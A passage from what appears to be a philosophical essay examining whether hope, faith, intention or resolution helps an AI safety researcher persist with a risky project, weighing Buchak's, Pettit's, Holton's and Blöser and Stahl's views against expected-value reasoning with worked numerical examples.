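In an example of Buchak's, taking a risk is worth 10 if some claim is true and 0 if it is false, while playing safe is worth 1 either way. Suppose the claim is that the main idea behind the researcher's project is sound, and she thinks this 50 percent likely. Starting the project is worth 5. She can first run a free test with a 20 percent chance of a bad result, which would lower the probability that the idea is sound to 5 percent. The project would then be worth 0.5, so she would play safe. There is a 49 percent chance that the test goes well and the idea is sound, so testing first is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.49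 × 10 = 5.1.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines the proof's assumptions. One assumption is that looking at the evidence doesn't itself change the chance of success. Another is that the person will respond to the evidence in the way she now thinks best. If a bad result would leave her too discouraged to do work that is still worth doing, as Pettit fears, the theorem doesn't apply to her.

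Buchak thinks that faith involves a willingness to commit to a risky action before seeing more evidence. If a man finds an envelope that would reveal whether his wife has been unfaithful, he shows faith in her by leaving it closed. He doesn't have to be certain that she has been faithful, or believe anything that his evidence doesn't support. He could open the envelope in public to prove his faith to others, as long as his own decision doesn't depend on what it contains.

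This is useful for AI safety because the researcher doesn't have to avoid bad news to stay committed. She can commit to finishing her project and still test her technique as harshly as possible, without using each result to decide whether to stay.

Buchak finds that, for people who maximize expected utility, such a commitment can be better than waiting if delay does harm. In the example, testing first gains 0.1, so the researcher should start at once if the delay would lose 0.2. This may often be true of AI safety work, since a result that arrives a year later may be too late to influence how companies build the next system.

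On Buchak's own theory, in which people can weigh probabilities cautiously or boldly, it can be rational to refuse free evidence. The table uses the same payoffs as before but a weaker test, in which a bad result lowers the probability only to 20 percent.

| How she weighs a probability *p* | Starting without the test | Testing first | What she does after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value: *p* | 5.00 | 5.00 | Carries on |
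| Hopeful: square root of *p* | 7.07 | 7.07 | Carries on |
| Cautious: *p* squared | 2.50 | 2.34 | Gives up |

The cautious researcher knows that a bad result would make her give up, even though the idea might still be sound. From her current standpoint, looking and then giving up if the result is bad is worse than going ahead regardless, so she would rather not look. She prefers this only because the evidence is inconclusive. With the stronger test, looking first is worth 2.64 to her, and she should look.

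So Buchak's argument for refusing free evidence assumes a person who avoids risk, whereas Rioux's account of hope assumes one who is inclined to take it. With these payoffs, someone who weights each probability by its square root never gains by refusing a free test. She gives up only if the chance of success falls below 1 percent, and in that case she is better off knowing that it has.

The argument can still apply to unlikely outcomes. In a letter published in *Lara Buchak replies* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013), Buchak stressed that faith is rational only with a sufficiently high credence. How high depends on the stakes. If success is worth 1,000 times as much as playing safe, even someone who squares probabilities should take a 10 percent chance of it, because she values that chance at 10 times as much as playing safe. Suppose she could first run a test with a 20 percent chance of a bad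 result, which would lower her chance of success to 2 percent. After a bad result she would quit, although the project would still have 20 times the expected value of playing safe. Testing first is worth only 9.3 times as much to her as playing safe, so she has a reason to commit herself beforehand.

Such a person is guarding against her own future caution. This does what Pettit wants hope to do, but calling it hope is odd, since she may feel no more hopeful than Alan. Martin suspects that what Pettit describes is closer to faith.

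Buchak later adds, in *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence* (2017), that faith means keeping the commitment when counter-evidence turns up, which lets people carry out long, risky projects they might otherwise abandon. In a talk described in The Harvard Salient's *Uncertain Faith Comes to Harvard*, she said that faith keeps us "from being blown about by the changing winds of evidence". Pettit says almost the same about hope. Neither has shown that only faith or hope can do this.

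### Plans, resolutions and promises

The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson argues in *Belief, Faith, and Hope* (2021) that each of these attitudes can make it rational to act as if something is true. She holds that rational action depends on both how likely a person thinks something is and what they want. Faith and hope include some desire for the thing itself, while belief has to be combined with a separate desire. A strong desire can therefore make up for discouraging evidence, and good odds can make up for fading desire, which helps explain how a long commitment can stay rational. A defender of expected-value reasoning can accept nearly all of this, because expected-value calculations also let large stakes make up for small chances.

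Michael Bratman explains steadiness in terms of intention, without mentioning hope. On his account, an intention guides what a person does, resists reconsideration and settles which options she takes seriously. A researcher who intends to spend the year on one experiment doesn't consider every job advertisement she sees. People with limited time need such intentions, because they would get little done if they reopened every question. *Hoping and Intending* (Mason 2021) uses Bratman's account to explain hope.

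Richard Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form to withstand temptations they expect. He defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily. He thinks it can be rational for someone to keep a resolution without reconsidering it, even if she would now drop it on reflection, because the temptation may have distorted her judgement.

Expected value can favour reviewing a commitment less often. Suppose a researcher reviews her project every month for five years, and each review carries a 5 percent chance that she leaves for something that only looks better. Her chance of finishing is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 percent. If she reviews it once a year with the same chance of error, her chance of finishing is about 77 percent. She can choose annual reviews on expected-value grounds because expected value is a standard for judging actions and needn't be the procedure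 she follows every month.

If she calculates one month that leaving is better, whether she should keep to this policy depends on why she got that result. If a rival project looks slightly better, she may well find that staying is better after all once she accounts for the chance that she is wrong and the time she would lose by switching. If she is gloomy because an experiment has just failed, her resolution keeps her from acting on a bad calculation. In both cases she stays because staying has the higher expected value.

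It is harder to explain why she should stay if leaving really is better. Suppose a foundation will pay for her project only if it trusts her to finish. Promising to finish has a high expected value when she applies. In the third year she gets an offer that would let her do slightly more good, even after counting the damage from breaking her promise. A contract with a penalty could keep her there. Without one, expected value can favour becoming someone who keeps such promises, but it can't give that person a reason to stay in the third year. Her honesty or her loyalty to her colleagues might. Hope is a less obvious candidate, since she can hope that the project succeeds while leaving it to someone else.

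Pettit's theory is more convincing for groups. A hundred people might each be willing to join a campaign for safer AI if they expected the others to join. If each of them thinks the others probably won't, nobody joins, and their low estimates turn out to be right. Pettit thinks groups escape this by openly agreeing to act as if everyone will do their part and the effort will succeed. The agreement gives each member better evidence that the others will take part, so acting on the assumption can help make it true. Expected-value reasoning can justify joining the agreement, but the group may still fall apart if members keep checking whether the others have lost heart.

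A plain intention may be enough to keep an individual researcher at work. Mason would say that such a researcher still hopes, because she thinks that to hope for something is to value it, regard it as uncertain and shape your intentions accordingly. But even on Mason's view, it is the intention that keeps the researcher working, and the researcher could have it without Bess's daydreams or Pettit's pretence.

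Mason begins with the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl's account of concentration camp prisoners who lost hope and would no longer get up, wash or respond to threats. These prisoners had lost all their goals, but a researcher who expects humanity to fail can still want to finish her experiment, see her friends and raise her children. Frankl's account therefore doesn't show that she would be unable to keep an intention.

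Intention may not do everything that hope does, though. Rioux thinks willpower helps people stick to a resolution when tempted, while hope helps them find new ways to reach a goal by keeping their attention on the possibility of success. If so, an intention could keep the researcher working without helping her think of another approach when the first one fails.

### Hopes that are part of who a person is

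These arguments mostly treat hope as a means to something else. In *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity* (2017), Blöser and Stahl argue that people have reason to keep some hopes whether or not they are useful. Their examples include a cancer patient's hope for recovery and an activist's hope for an end to world hunger.

Blöser and Stahl rely on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea of a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as "parent" or "activist". Such an identity comes with commitments, and they think hoping can be one of them. Parents hope for their children's happiness as part of being parents, not because they have found that hoping helps. If an activist resigned herself to never seeing the change she wants, some things would stop counting as reasons for her, and she would lose part of who she is. This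 gives her a reason to keep hoping, which may outweigh the drawbacks.

A person's self-image can also give her a reason not to hope. Blöser and Stahl describe a cancer patient who would benefit from hoping for a very unlikely recovery, but who thinks such a hope is childish and doesn't fit her idea of herself as a rational person. They think she can reasonably refuse to hope. An AI safety researcher who prides herself on facing facts might refuse for the same reason, even if hope would make her more productive.

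Expected value theory can accommodate all this, because it doesn't say which outcomes are valuable. If it matters in itself that the researcher remains the person she is, she can count that as part of the outcome. Blöser and Stahl would be right that her hope isn't merely a means, but it would still have a place in the calculation, unless the calculation counts only lives saved.

Some commitments don't fit even the broader calculation. Tony, whose son disappeared eight years ago, might agree that he could do more good, even for himself, by giving up the search, and still keep searching. If his policy were to search only as long as the policy did more good than giving up, his commitment to his son would be different and weaker. Someone could be committed to humanity's survival in the same unconditional way, and no calculation of what her commitment achieves would explain it.

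But her commitment would be to humanity's survival rather than to her current project. Blöser and Stahl say that an activist needn't hope that any particular series of events turns out well, but only be able to hope when a promising movement comes along. If the researcher learns that her technique can't work, her commitment to survival gives her a reason to drop the technique. Tony's commitment is harder to redirect because it is to his son in particular.

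Identity can still keep a person on the wrong project if she thinks of herself as the one who will make a particular technique work. Blöser and Stahl accept that people can have good reason to give up an identity, either because they no longer think it valuable or because the world no longer allows them to live by it, as with a 19th-century nobleman. They also discuss the philosopher Jonathan Lear's account of Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow Nation, who kept hoping for some good future after the Crow had lost the way of life that gave their hopes meaning. Such a hope is so general that almost no news could defeat it, but it is also too general to help anyone choose what to work on.

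### Staying too long

Suppose the researcher gets a discouraging result two years into her five-year project. She could save 60 lives in expectation by spending the remaining three years on something else. Finishing the project would save 300 lives if the idea behind it is sound, and none otherwise. She should therefore stay if the idea has more than a 20 percent chance of being sound.

If hope keeps her there when the chance is only 5 percent, she gives up 60 expected lives to save 15, a loss of 45. If she loses heart and leaves when the chance is 40 percent, she gives up 120 to save 60, a loss of 60. Hope is worth having if she is more likely to leave too early than too late. That depends on her temperament, so advice to keep hoping could help one researcher and harm another.

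Staying too long can do harm as well as waste her time. If she goes on promoting a safety technique that doesn't work, a company might rely on it and release a dangerous system that it would otherwise have held back. Her work would then have a negative expected value, and persisting would lower that value further.

She can reduce these risks by deciding in advance what would make her stop, for example an estimated chance of success below 20 percent at the annual review. Between reviews she can work as hopefully as she likes. At the review she needs an unbiased estimate, which may be hard for her to make if she has spent a year acting as if success were likely. She would be safer getting the estimate from a colleague who hasn't been trying to stay hopeful about the project.
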